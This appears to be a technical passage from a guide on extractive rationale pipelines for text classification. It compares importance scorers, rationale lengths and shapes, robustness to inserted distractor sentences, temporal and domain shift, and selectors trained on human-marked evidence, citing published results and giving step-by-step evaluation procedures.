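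The change in rationale length may also have contributed to the drop. The Yelp predictor trained on about 15 words per review but received only three or four from an SST sentence and about five from an IMDB review. The drop on IMDB was also large, at 10.6 points. Pipelines that moved from short rationales to Yelp's longer ones lost at most 3.2 points with scaled attention. A builder could separate the two causes by training the Yelp predictor on three or four words per review and testing it on SST again.

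Chrysostomou and Aletras found that input times gradient and integrated gradients produced the most similar rankings when the support model came from another domain, but also the worst predictors. They take this as a sign that scorers with less stable rankings rely less on accidental associations in the training data. A simpler explanation is that the gradient-based scorers pick the same uninformative words whatever the training domain.

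The same study tested HardKuma, a jointly trained pipeline, and found no significant loss in nine of the 12 pairs. This doesn't make HardKuma the more accurate choice, because both it and its full-input model used a recurrent network that was weaker than BERT. Some results also varied so widely that even a large loss would not count as significant. When trained on SST and tested on IMDB, for example, HardKuma scored 6.2 points below its full-input model, with a standard deviation of 15.1.

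### Newer texts

Texts also change over time within a single domain. Zhao and colleagues divided six data sets by date, trained on the older texts, and tested on other texts from the same period and from two later periods. Two of the data sets are new here. In FactCheck, the classifier separates truthful stories from misinformation, and in X-FACT, it rates short statements on a scale from true to false. The pipeline, FRESH with scaled attention, kept 20% of each text. The table gives the accuracy drop in points of macro F1, where a negative number means the predictor beat the full-input model.

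| Data set | Training texts end | Same period | First later period | Last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | December 2006 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| FactCheck | May 2019 | −0.7 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| Yelp | December 2018 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| X-FACT | August 2016 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 8.2 |
| Amazon, digital music | May 2016 | 5.7 | 11.2 | 8.0 |
| Amazon, pantry | July 2017 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 10.3 |

On AG News, FactCheck and Yelp, the drop barely changed. The FactCheck result is the most striking because the vocabulary had shifted by its last test period, May 2020 to July 2021. The rationales often included "web", "site" and "published" in the older stories, and "video", "social" and "post" in the newest ones. Without retraining, the selector evidently adapted to a change in how misinformation spread.

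Zhao and colleagues name X-FACT as the only exception to the general pattern and suggest that its many classes and small training set explain this. Their figures give stronger evidence of an exception in the Amazon reviews. The increase in the drop on X-FACT is small enough to be random variation between runs, but the drop on digital music nearly doubled in the first later period, from 5.7 to 11.2 points, and the drop on pantry reviews grew in both later periods.

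A predictor's score can fall on new data even if selection gives up no more accuracy than before. On digital music, the predictor fell from 63.6 to 50.2 by the last period, but the full-input model also fell, from 69.3 to 58.2, so most of the predictor's decline would have happened without a selector. To separate the two effects, a builder has to run both models on the same new texts.

DeepLIFT's results were erratic. On pantry reviews, its predictor scored 68.6 when Zhao and colleagues split the data at random, but 54.2 when they trained it on a somewhat smaller set of older reviews and tested it on reviews from the same period. Scaled attention fell from 66.2 to 62.2. The order of the two best scorers can therefore change even between two versions of one data set.

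### Text inserted to mislead the classifier

Hiding most of a text might protect a classifier from misleading sentences that someone adds to the text, because the predictor never sees a sentence that the selector skips. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* by adding one sentence to each test input without changing the correct label. For example, they added "The tea looks horrible" to a positive beer review.

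Unlike FRESH, both pipelines were trained jointly. VIB samples its selections during training and limits how much information they pass on. SPECTRA finds each selection by solving an optimization problem, with no random sampling. The table gives accuracy in percent (F1 for SQuAD, where the model must find the answer to a question in a passage) before and after the insertion.

| Data set | Full-input model | VIB | SPECTRA |
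|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact checking) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Both pipelines lost less than the full-input model on four of the five tasks. On beer reviews, they lost about 30 points less. On SQuAD, however, the pipelines started so far behind that the full-input model still scored higher after the insertion, despite losing more.

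Hotel reviews are the exception, and Chen and colleagues traced the problem to the selector. The task is to judge whether the reviewer found the hotel clean. When they inserted "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time, compared with half the time when the adjective was "old" or "new". On beer reviews, it selected the adjective in a similar sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time. If the selector picks words that usually matter for the task regardless of what they describe, the predictor receives the misleading word with less context than a full-input model would have.

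The position of the inserted sentence also mattered. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last. Chen and colleagues added two random Wikipedia sentences to each training text and taught the selector to skip them, which raised VIB's accuracy under attack on FEVER from 82.6% to 87.0%.

These results don't show how FRESH would behave. There is reason to expect less protection, because FRESH takes its scores from a full-text classifier, the kind of model that fell to 59.5% on beer reviews. If "horrible" changes the support model's prediction, a gradient-based scorer will probably rank it highly, and the selector will pass it on.

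### Training a steadier support model

Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, kept the usual scorers and changed the support model. During training, they penalized the model for large gradients and for changing its output when the word embeddings changed by a tiny amount. They also repeatedly masked the 15% of tokens with the lowest integrated-gradients scores and trained the attention weights to match those scores. Training took 2.1 times as long, but the finished model takes no extra time to run.

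With the robustly trained support model, a DeepLIFT pipeline that kept 10% of each Yelp review scored 97.1, slightly above the 96.9 of an ordinary full-input model. Label leakage alone probably does not explain this result, because the support model scored 96.1 on full reviews, and a predictor that only decoded its answers would score about the same. Yelp is the only one of the six data sets where a pipeline beat the full-input model on familiar texts. On the other five, the best predictor scored 0.8 to 4.5 points below the robustly trained model.

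The gains were largest on unfamiliar texts. With scaled attention, the pipeline trained on Yelp rose from 59.3 to 82.0 on SST. The rationale lengths hadn't changed, so the shorter test rationales can't have been the whole problem. With DeepLIFT, the pipeline trained on SST rose from 64.0 to 81.1 on IMDB. Plain attention improved on only two of the 12 unfamiliar pairs, both with SST as the training data, and the pipeline trained on Yelp fell from 69.8 to 58.1 on SST.

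Some of the improvement may come from other changes in training. Li and colleagues trained their predictors for ten passes over the data, but their comparison figures are identical to those of Chrysostomou and Aletras, who trained for five. A fair test would change only the support model.

Their results also show that sufficiency can change greatly with little change in the predictor's score. On pantry reviews, robust training raised DeepLIFT's sufficiency from 0.19 to 0.82, because the support model now kept its prediction when given only a few words. The predictor's score rose only from 67.2 to 68.0.

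### Choosing a scorer

Scaled attention is the best starting point for a BERT-size pipeline, but the exceptions are large enough that a builder should compare it with alternatives on the actual task:

1. Fix the rationale length and the selection rule, then train one support model. Every scorer can use the same one. Train a full-input model with several random seeds for comparison, and use development data for all scores until the last step.
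2. Score the texts with scaled attention, DeepLIFT and plain attention, and add random selection as a control. If the task includes a question, add gradients, since they beat plain attention on MultiRC. Exclude markers and formatting tokens from every ranking.
3. Train one predictor for each scorer. Drop any scorer that trails by ten points or more, because a gap of that size is unlikely to come from random seeds. Don't drop one for low sufficiency or comprehensiveness.
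4. Train the remaining candidates with about five seeds each. On familiar reviews, scaled attention and DeepLIFT were often less than a point apart, which a single run can't resolve.
5. Label a few hundred texts from the place where the pipeline will run, such as last month's reviews or another product category. Compare each candidate with the full-input model on these texts. With 400 texts and an accuracy of 80%, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2 points, enough to detect a failure like the one from Yelp to SST.
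6. If outsiders can add text to the input, insert misleading sentences and count how often each selector picks them. Include words that matter for the task, since "dirty" fooled the hotel selector far more often than "old" did.
7. Investigate any predictor that clearly beats the full-input model. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests on FactCheck, a DeepLIFT predictor scored 83.9 against 74.4 for the full text. Before accepting a gain of that size, check whether the full-input model cut off long texts and whether the selection leaks the label.
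8. Choose the candidate with the smallest drop on the new texts, unless it does much worse on familiar ones, and run it on the test set once.

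## Choosing the length and shape of the rationale

A fair comparison of scorers holds the rationale's length and shape fixed, so the builder has to choose both separately from the scorer. A longer rationale usually reduces accuracy less, but it gives the user more text to search for the reason. Published lengths are hard to apply to a new data set because researchers nearly always report them as percentages.

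### Why percentages mislead

The rationales in Jain and colleagues' 2020 experiments were about 3 words long for an SST sentence (20% of the text), 6 for an AG News item (20%), 35 for an Evidence Inference abstract (10%) and 218 for a film review (30%). The film review rationale was about seven times the length of a complete AG News item.

A fixed percentage also produces rationales of very different lengths within one data set. In the SST test set, a 20% rationale contains ten words for the longest sentence, which has 52, but only one word for a five-word sentence. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) gives the example "It's just incredibly dull", whose 20% rationale is "incredibly". That word could just as easily appear in a positive review, and adding "dull" would have made the label clear.

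The measured length of a rationale also depends on the unit. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, ran a word-deleting program called LLMLingua-2 on MultiRC passages at a nominal retention rate of 25%. It kept 20% of the words, 23% of the tokens and 28% of the characters, because it deletes short words like "the" and "of" first. Lengths can be compared across studies only if each study reports them as token counts and names the tokenizer.

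### Accuracy at different lengths

Jain and colleagues tested FRESH at two lengths on each data set and concluded that it still works under tight length limits, but two lengths are too few to show where accuracy levels off. The test did show a practical advantage of training the parts separately. They had to repeat the hyperparameter search at the new length for the jointly trained 2016 method, while FRESH has no such settings.

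In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested a pipeline called LimitedInk, which trains the selector and predictor jointly and forces the selector to pick a set number of tokens. They trained one model for each of five rationale lengths, from 10% to 50% of the input tokens, and reported the best model's scores. One of the datasets, BoolQ, consists of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles. Scores are F1 averaged over classes, weighted by class size.

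| Data set | Best length | Full-input model | LimitedInk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 50% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| BoolQ | 30% | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Evidence Inference | 50% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| MultiRC | 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| FEVER | 40% | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The drop is close to zero or negative everywhere, but these figures are flattering. Three of the five best lengths are the longest that Shen and colleagues allowed, and they report whichever of five models had the best test score. The gain on BoolQ probably reflects a weak full-input model, since another BERT-based study reached 0.66 there with the same metric. The table also doesn't show how much a 10% rationale would have lowered the score.

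Shen and colleagues did measure how length affects people. They took 100 film reviews that the model had labelled correctly, showed readers only part of each, and asked for the sentiment. With 10% of the review, some 73 words on average, readers got 61% right from the model's rationales and 63% from random text. The rationales pulled ahead as they grew:

| Share shown | Words of an average review | Macro F1, rationale | Macro F1, random text |
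|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 146 | 0.705 | 0.675 |
| 30% | 218 | 0.770 | 0.705 |
| 40% | 291 | 0.805 | 0.705 |
| 50% | 364 | 0.815 | 0.745 |

The readers' gains levelled off when they saw around 40% of the text, more than most studies keep of these reviews. The experiment covers only one data set and one selector. A FRESH predictor can do well on far less text, reaching a macro F1 of 87.9 on IMDB with five words per review. A rationale long enough for the predictor may therefore be too short for a human reader.

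### Building the length into the training objective

Jointly trained pipelines can learn to respect a target length. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, start from a principle called the information bottleneck: the rationale *Z* should carry as little information as possible about the text *X* and as much as possible about the label *Y*. In terms of mutual information *I*, the goal is to minimize

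*I*(*X*, *Z*) − *β* · *I*(*Z*, *Y*)

where *β* sets the balance between the two. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for real text, so Paranjape and colleagues derive a loss that a neural network can minimize instead. Their selector works on whole sentences and gives sentence *j* a probability *θ*ⱼ of entering the rationale. The builder sets a target share *π*. The loss is

prediction error + *β* · Σⱼ [*θ*ⱼ log(*θ*ⱼ/*π*) + (1 − *θ*ⱼ) log((1 − *θ*ⱼ)/(1 − *π*))]

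In this version, *β* is the weight on the length term and is set to 1. The bracket is zero when *θ*ⱼ equals *π* and grows as the two move apart. With *π* = 0.2 and natural logarithms, it is 1.15 for a sentence included with probability 0.9 and 0.18 for one included with probability 0.01. Giving every sentence a probability of 0.2 makes the penalty zero, but then the selection is random and the prediction error stays high. The selector therefore learns to move a probability away from 0.2 only where this reduces the prediction error by more than it increases the penalty.

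An older kind of penalty applies only when the rationale is longer than the target, and it tends to make rationales too short. With a target of 25% on MultiRC, rationales averaged 11% of the sentences under that penalty and 26% under the bottleneck loss. On BoolQ, with a target of 20%, the averages were 4% and 22%.

The resulting accuracy was less impressive. The table gives the same size-weighted F1 as before, out of 100.

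| Data set | Sentences kept | Full-input model | Bottleneck pipeline | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 20% | 89.5 | 84.7 | 4.8 |
| MultiRC | 25% | 66.8 | 62.1 | 4.7 |
| Movies | 40% | 91.0 | 84.0 | 7.0 |
| BoolQ | 20% | 65.6 | 65.2 | 0.4 |
| Evidence Inference | 20% | 52.1 | 46.3 | 5.8 |

On Movies this pipeline lost 7 points with 40% of the sentences, while FRESH lost 1 point with 30% of the words. So length alone doesn't determine the drop. The two pipelines also differ in how they train and in whether they select sentences or words, and these results can't separate their effects.

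Paranjape and colleagues also varied *π* on FEVER. As the rationales got longer, accuracy rose and agreement with human-marked evidence fell, as expected given that people had marked only a few sentences. When the model learned *π* in another experiment, it kept 96% of each FEVER document and scored 88.5 on development data. With a penalty for high *π*, it kept 14% and scored 85.6, about 3 points lower. On Movies, going from 98% to 45% lowered the score by 4 points. Without the penalty, nothing in training favored short rationales, so the builder can't leave the choice of length to training.

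### Scattered words or one passage

Jain and colleagues' FRESH results only partly support their view that top-k rationales lead to slightly more accurate predictions than contiguous ones. The table shows the change in the predictor's macro F1, in points, when they switched from top-k to contiguous rationales of the same length.

| Data set | Attention | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 0 | +2 |
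| AG News | −3 | −1 |
| Evidence Inference | +2 | +5 |
| Movies | −1 | +1 |
| MultiRC | 0 | +1 |

Contiguous rationales did better than top-k rationales in five of the ten comparisons and worse in three. In most cases the ranges over random seeds overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. The exception is AG News with attention, where the worst top-k run beat the best contiguous one. Topic words in news items often appear throughout the sentence, so a six-word span can't include them all.

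The better shape depends on the scorer. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that switching from top-k to contiguous rationales lowered accuracy for attention, scaled attention and DeepLIFT but raised it for integrated gradients and often for input times gradient. On IMDB, with about five words per review, the switch lowered accuracy from 87.9 to 83.2 for scaled attention and raised it from 59.7 to 82.5 for integrated gradients. This is probably because integrated gradients gives noisy scores for single words, and summing them over a span averages out some of the noise. A builder who tests scorers only with top-k rationales would reject integrated gradients for low accuracy that contiguous rationales largely correct.

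People prefer passages. In the 2020 study with human readers, they rated how easy each rationale was to read on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Rationale | Movies | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| FRESH, contiguous | 3.88 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, scattered words | 3.63 | 2.50 |
| Random, contiguous | 3.80 | 3.49 |
| Random, scattered words | 2.07 | 2.39 |

On film reviews, FRESH's scattered words were almost as readable as its contiguous passages, perhaps because the 218 highest-scoring words of a review are often adjacent. On MultiRC, the scattered words were barely more readable than random words. Contiguous passages are the better choice for MultiRC because they did not reduce the predictor's accuracy. On AG News, the builder has to weigh 3 points of accuracy against readability.

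### One budget for the whole data set

Some texts need longer rationales than others, so selecting a fixed share of every text may take too many words from easy texts and too few from difficult ones. Jain and colleagues instead tried sharing one budget across the whole data set. For top-k rationales, they reserved a small minimum for every text and gave the rest of the budget to the highest-scoring tokens anywhere in the data. For contiguous rationales, they began with a short span in each text and repeatedly added one token to whichever span's total score would rise the most.

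Sharing didn't help. With top-k rationales, the score rose slightly in five of nine usable comparisons and fell slightly in four, but none of these changes was significant. With contiguous rationales, it fell in all ten comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.3 points, with the largest drops on AG News.

The procedure may explain why contiguous rationales suffered. In the earlier invented review, "The plot is thin but the acting shines", the best two-word span is "acting shines", with a total score of .43. The best three-word span scores .45, the best four-word span .60 and the best five-word span, "thin but the acting shines", .85. Because the third word adds only .02, the program allocates words to other reviews instead and never reaches the next two words, which would add .40 and include the criticism. Top-k rationales don't have this problem, because each additional word scores no higher than the one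 before.

Attention scores also aren't comparable between texts, just as they aren't between windows of one long text. A word in a ten-word sentence gets a higher weight on average than a word in a forty-word sentence, so ranking words from all texts together would favour short sentences, which need the extra words least.

Jain and colleagues divided the budget for rationale length across the whole test set, so one review's rationale depended on the other reviews. A pipeline that handles texts one at a time can't do that. It would need a fixed score threshold chosen on the development data, and the average rationale length could then drift on new texts.

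### A different length for each text

In their paper on flexible rationales, Chrysostomou and Aletras choose a length for each text separately. The method needs only a full-input model, importance scores and a maximum length *N*:

1. Run the model on the full text and record its class probabilities.
2. Mask the highest-scoring token, run the model again, and measure how far the probabilities have moved. (They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.)
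3. Repeat with the top two tokens masked, then the top three, and so on up to *N*. For contiguous rationales, mask the best span of each length.
4. Keep the length at which the probabilities moved furthest.

Suppose the model gives a review a 0.95 probability of being negative, and masking one, two, three and four words lowers this to 0.80, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.48. The method picks two words because masking two lowers the probability most. Testing each length takes another forward pass, so on long texts Chrysostomou and Aletras tested lengths in steps of 2% of the text. This cut the time for a MultiRC passage from about 3 seconds to half a second.

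When the usual fixed lengths were used as maximums, the average rationale shrank from 20% to 16% of the text on SST and AG News, from 20% to 15% on MultiRC and from 10% to 7% on Evidence Inference. This shortened the average rationale by less than one word on SST and one or two words on AG News, but by about 15 words on MultiRC and 11 on Evidence Inference.

These averages had to be shorter than the old length, because that length was the maximum. When Chrysostomou and Aletras doubled the maximum, the average rose to 30% on SST and about 15% on Evidence Inference. The method therefore selects around three quarters of the maximum the builder sets, presumably because masking more words tends to change the probabilities more and the method doesn't penalize length. This means the selected length doesn't show how many words a text needs.

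They wanted to explain an existing model, so they didn't train a predictor on the shorter rationales, and their results don't measure the accuracy drop. They report that comprehensiveness mostly held steady or improved and that sufficiency mostly fell a little, but neither measure reliably indicates how well a retrained predictor will do.

A rationale that explains a model's prediction well can leave out evidence that a new predictor would need. In one example, a medical abstract reports that one treatment did better at 3 and 6 months but that there was no difference at 12 months. Asked about 12 months, the model wrongly answered "increased significantly". The fixed-length rationale included the sentence with the correct answer. The shorter one stopped at "3", which explains the model's mistake better but omits that sentence.

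Variable lengths also make label leakage easier. If negative reviews systematically get shorter rationales, the predictor can learn to infer the label from length. Anyone using this method should check how well rationale length alone predicts the label.

### How much text newer language models need

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues published measurements on three data sets familiar from rationale research. They asked gpt-6-luna, an OpenAI model, whether each sentence was needed for a given question, kept the quarter of the sentences it rated most likely to be needed, and had the same model answer from those. The table gives percent accuracy on the question used to select the sentences, and the share of that question's human-marked evidence that was kept.

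| Data set | Full text | Selected quarter | Random quarter | Evidence kept by selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 89 | 77 | 67 | 49% |
| FEVER | 92 | 92 | 56 | 80% |
| Evidence Inference | 90 | 91 | 70 | 96% |

Selecting a quarter of the sentences was enough when they included most of the evidence. On MultiRC, they included only half of the evidence, and accuracy fell by 12 points. Selecting half of the sentences reduced the loss to 6 points. The BERT-size pipelines of 2020 lost only 1 to 5 points on MultiRC, but their full-input models scored below 0.70, so they had less accuracy to lose.

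These losses aren't strictly accuracy drops, because Yao and colleagues prompted a finished model instead of training a predictor on the extracts, so the model had no chance to adapt to fragments. The tasks also differ from those in the FRESH experiments. For Evidence Inference, Yao and colleagues used complete articles averaging 112 sentences and asked whether a difference was significant, yes or no, while Jain and colleagues used abstracts and three possible answers.

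A large model may also rely on facts learned in training instead of the rationale. When LLMLingua-2 had removed at least four fifths of the important words from the evidence for a true FEVER claim, gpt-6-luna still labeled the claim supported 56% of the time. The remaining text was nearly useless, so some of these answers probably came from training. With such a predictor, a short rationale can score well without containing the reason for the answer.

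The shape of the rationale still matters for newer models. Given a quarter of the tokens, gpt-6-luna scored 81% on MultiRC with scattered words that LLMLingua-2 had picked without using the question, and 79% with whole sentences picked for the question. That gap could be chance, but surprisingly, ignoring the question didn't lower accuracy. Dropping words like "the" leaves room for more of the words that carry meaning. On FEVER, the sentences did better, scoring 93% against 80% for the scattered words.

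The experiments in *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* suggest that a better selector can make a shorter selection sufficient. When language models extracted statistical evidence, their average F1 was 0.25 with twenty paragraphs from a standard search and 0.26 with five paragraphs that a language model had picked from thirty candidates. The best length also depended on the model reading the text. Given twenty paragraphs instead of the full article of some 18,000 tokens, GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.18 to 0.29, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.35 to 0.25. These extraction scores don't transfer to a classifier, but they are a good reason to repeat the length test after changing the predictor.

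### Running a length sweep

Since no published length transfers reliably, the builder should measure the drop at several lengths:

1. Decide how large an accuracy drop is acceptable before looking at any results. Otherwise it is tempting to pick an attractive length and call its drop acceptable.
2. Choose five or six lengths that roughly double each time, such as 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 words. If texts vary a lot in length, use percentages with a minimum of a few words, and record the actual word counts.
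3. Train the support model once and score every text. The same scores serve for all lengths.
4. At each length, train and test a new predictor with about five random seeds for both top-k and contiguous rationales.
5. Train the full-input model with the same number of seeds, and add predictors for random rationales at each length. If random text does nearly as well as the selected text, the length is too generous to show that the selector works.
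6. Plot the mean drop on development data against length, with its spread over seeds. For each length, compute an upper limit for the drop by adding about two standard errors to the mean.
7. Take the shortest length whose upper limit is within the tolerance, and run that pipeline on the test set once.

Here is an invented example for one shape. The full-input model averages 90.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 over five seeds.

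| Words kept | Predictor (standard deviation) | Mean drop | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0 (1.5) | 9.0 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 85.8 (1.2) | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 88.2 (0.8) | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 40 | 88.7 (0.6) | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 80 | 88.9 (0.6) | 1.1 | 1.8 |

With a tolerance of 3 points, the builder should keep 20 words. With a tolerance of 2 points, the mean drop at 20 words would pass but its upper limit would not, so the rationale needs 40 words. The limits cover only the variation between seeds. To include the uncertainty from a small development set, the builder can resample the texts and recompute the drop. If both shapes pass at the same length, the builder can choose the contiguous one because it is easier to read.

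## Training the selector on human-marked evidence or a language model's choices

A selector that reliably finds the right text can keep the rationale short without losing accuracy. FRESH's importance scores come from a support model trained only on labels, but some data sets also include passages that people marked as evidence. Developers can train the selector on those passages, or on similar ones marked by a large language model.

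### What perfect selection could achieve

Paranjape and colleagues trained and tested a predictor only on human-marked evidence, which simulates a selector that always agrees with people. The table compares it with a full-input model and three pipelines. Two are versions of their jointly trained information-bottleneck pipeline, one trained without human marks and one with marks for 25% of the training texts. The third, BERT-to-BERT, trains its parts separately and uses all the marks. Scores are size-weighted F1, out of 100.

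| Data set | Full text | Human-marked evidence | Joint, no marks | Joint, 25% marked | BERT-to-BERT, all marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 | 91.8 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 85.0 |
| MultiRC | 66.8 | 76.6 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 63.3 |
| Movies | 91.0 | 97.0 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 86.0 |
| BoolQ | 65.6 | 85.9 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 52.1 | 71.7 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 70.8 |

The predictor with human-marked evidence beat the full-input model on all five data sets, by 2 to 20 points, so better selection could in principle eliminate the accuracy drop.

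A real selector probably can't achieve all of that gain, because people marked the text that supports the *correct* label. In a negative review with some praise, they would mark the criticism and skip the praise. A selector doesn't know a new review's label, so it can't always do the same.

The largest gains, on BoolQ and Evidence Inference, are partly due to the full-input model seeing only part of each article. The articles in these data sets are too long for BERT, so Paranjape and colleagues gave it one window of text per article, chosen by word overlap with the question. On Evidence Inference, only 51.8% of the windows contained the marked evidence.

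### Pipelines trained on marked sentences

Supervised pipelines with separately trained parts are older than FRESH. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, tested two of them on a collection of data sets with human-marked evidence. The first, which Eric Lehman and colleagues had developed for medical trials, works as follows:

1. Split each training text into sentences.
2. Train a small recurrent network to tell marked sentences from unmarked ones, using a new random sample of unmarked sentences in each pass through the data.
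3. Train a second network of much the same design to predict the label from the marked sentences.
4. For a new text, let the first network choose the sentences and the second predict the label from them.

The second pipeline, BERT-to-BERT, replaces both networks with BERT. In both pipelines, the predictor trains on sentences that people chose but receives the selector's choices at test time. This mismatch can itself lower accuracy.

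The table compares the two pipelines with a full-input model that combines BERT and a recurrent network. The last column gives the token F1 between BERT-to-BERT's rationales and the human marks, where 1 is a perfect match. Task scores are accuracy for CoS-E and macro F1 for the other datasets.

| Data set | Full-input model | Recurrent pipeline | BERT-to-BERT | Drop for BERT-to-BERT | Match with human marks |
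|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.870 | 0.691 | 0.877 | −0.007 | 0.81 |
| MultiRC | 0.655 | 0.614 | 0.633 | 0.022 | 0.41 |
| Movies | 0.970 | 0.750 | 0.860 | 0.110 | 0.15 |
| CoS-E | 0.487 | – | 0.344 | 0.143 | 0.52 |
| e-SNLI | 0.960 | – | 0.733 | 0.227 | 0.70 |

The recurrent pipeline's losses come partly from its weaker networks, so BERT-to-BERT gives the fairer comparison. On FEVER, its selector found most of the marked evidence and the pipeline lost no accuracy. On e-SNLI, its selections matched the marks nearly as well, but the pipeline lost 22.7 points. On Movies, it lost 11 points, while FRESH lost about 1 point in its own experiments without using human-marked evidence.

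The table omits Evidence Inference because the full-input model for that data set used older word vectors instead of BERT. In Paranjape and colleagues' comparison, BERT-to-BERT beat the full-input model on Evidence Inference by almost 19 points. The articles average about 4,800 tokens. A selector that reads one sentence at a time can search a whole article, while the full-input model could read only the part that fit in its input window. BERT-to-BERT also used SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific text, so selection may not account for the entire gain.

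### Marking only some of the texts

Jain and colleagues tested whether human marks improve the version of FRESH that has a tagger. For Evidence Inference and MultiRC, they added human marks for 0%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the training texts to the targets derived from importance scores. The marks raised the predictor's score slightly on Evidence Inference and not at all on MultiRC.

The MultiRC result is disappointing because using the human-marked evidence instead of the full text gives a 10-point gain, but the selector apparently can't learn to find that evidence. One possible reason is that the 24,029 training examples come from only 400 passages, so they include many questions but little variety of text.

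DeYoung and colleagues ran a similar test with the jointly trained 2016 method on seven data sets. Training the selector on human marks changed the task score by at most 0.014. On e-SNLI, the selector's agreement with human marks rose from 0.38 to 0.69, but the task score rose only from 0.903 to 0.917.

Paranjape and colleagues reported a better result with marks for a quarter of the training texts. For those texts, they replaced the length penalty in their training objective with a penalty for missing marked sentences:

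prediction error + *γ* · Σⱼ (−*m*ⱼ log *θ*ⱼ)

Here *m*ⱼ is 1 if people marked sentence *j* and 0 otherwise, *θ*ⱼ is the selector's probability of including it, and *γ* sets the weight of the penalty. Raising *θ*ⱼ for a marked sentence from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts its penalty from 2.30 to 0.11. The formula doesn't penalize including extra sentences, but at test time the selector keeps a fixed share of each text.

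They concluded that training the selector on human-marked evidence closed the gap with the full-input model on FEVER, MultiRC and BoolQ, three of the five data sets. Their figures support this for FEVER, where the gap shrank from 4.8 points to 0.7, and for MultiRC, where it shrank from 4.7 to 0.4, but not for BoolQ, where it widened from 0.4 to 2.2. On Movies and Evidence Inference, the gap stayed above 5 points. Marking more than a quarter of the texts brought diminishing returns.

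Whether a gain like the one on FEVER is worth the cost of marking evidence depends on who marks it. DeYoung and colleagues paid annotators $8.50 an hour to mark all the evidence in film reviews, which took about five minutes per review. At that rate, marking a quarter of the 1,600 training reviews would take 33 hours and cost under $300. Medical professionals needed 31 minutes per trial article, at an average cost of $13, so marking a quarter of the 1,924 training articles would cost about $6,250.

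### A baseline that human marks made worse

Chan and colleagues also trained a version of their FRESH baseline whose selector learned from human-marked evidence. The table gives the task scores out of 100, with standard deviations in brackets. It also gives the average length of a marked passage in the training data, which DeYoung and colleagues measured.

| Data set | Full-input model | FRESH | FRESH with human marks | Tokens per marked passage |
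|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 93.8 | 78.8 (6.5) | 79.0 (5.2) | not measured |
| e-SNLI | 90.8 | 72.9 (8.7) | 73.4 (12.9) | 1.8 |
| CoS-E | 63.6 | 24.8 (3.5) | 20.4 (0.7) | 7.4 |
| Movies | 95.3 | 94.0 (1.4) | 74.8 (12.2) | 7.7 |
| MultiRC | 69.8 | 64.5 (3.4) | 38.4 (5.3) | 21.5 |

Training the selector on human-marked evidence made almost no difference to the score on SST and e-SNLI. The score fell by 19 points on Movies and by 26 on MultiRC, where it was little more than the 36 points a predictor gets by always giving the same answer.

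The selector had learned to pick the tokens people mark. On Movies, its token F1 against the human marks was 89.5 out of 100, compared with 48.3 for the importance scores. The 89.5 is suspiciously high, because DeYoung and colleagues found that individual annotators matched the majority's marks with an F1 of only 80. The two papers may have calculated F1 differently. But the match with human marks improved on all five data sets, and the task score didn't improve noticeably on any.

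One possible explanation for Movies is that annotators marked only 9% of the text in the training reviews, compared with 31% in the test reviews. When DeYoung and colleagues asked annotators to mark *all* the evidence in 50 validation reviews, they marked 19% of the text. A selector trained on incomplete marks learns to reject evidence that annotators left unmarked. This probably hurt BERT-to-BERT, which uses unmarked sentences as negative examples.

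Sparse marks are a weaker explanation for Chan and colleagues' result. They kept a fixed share of the highest-scoring tokens, so sparse marks would matter only if they made the ranking worse, and the ranking agreed well with the test marks. Sparse marks also do not explain the MultiRC result, where the marks cover 17% of the training text and 19% of the validation text.

Human-marked evidence isn't too thin for a predictor either. Paranjape and colleagues' predictor scored 97.0 on Movies and 76.6 on MultiRC with nothing else.

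A better explanation is that marks don't rank the words within a passage. Suppose an annotator marks "the whole thing was a complete waste of time". Training on this mark doesn't teach the selector to score "waste" above "thing" or "of". This doesn't matter if the rationale is long enough to include the whole phrase. But Chan and colleagues averaged their results over rationale lengths from 1% to 50% of the text, and 1% of a film review is about eight words. At that length, the selector may pick arbitrary words from several marked passages, whereas importance scores would favour words like "waste".

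The results across data sets fit this explanation. Training on human marks did not lower the score on e-SNLI, where the average marked passage is less than two tokens long, or on SST, where the printed examples are mostly single words. The score fell on all three data sets with longer marked passages.

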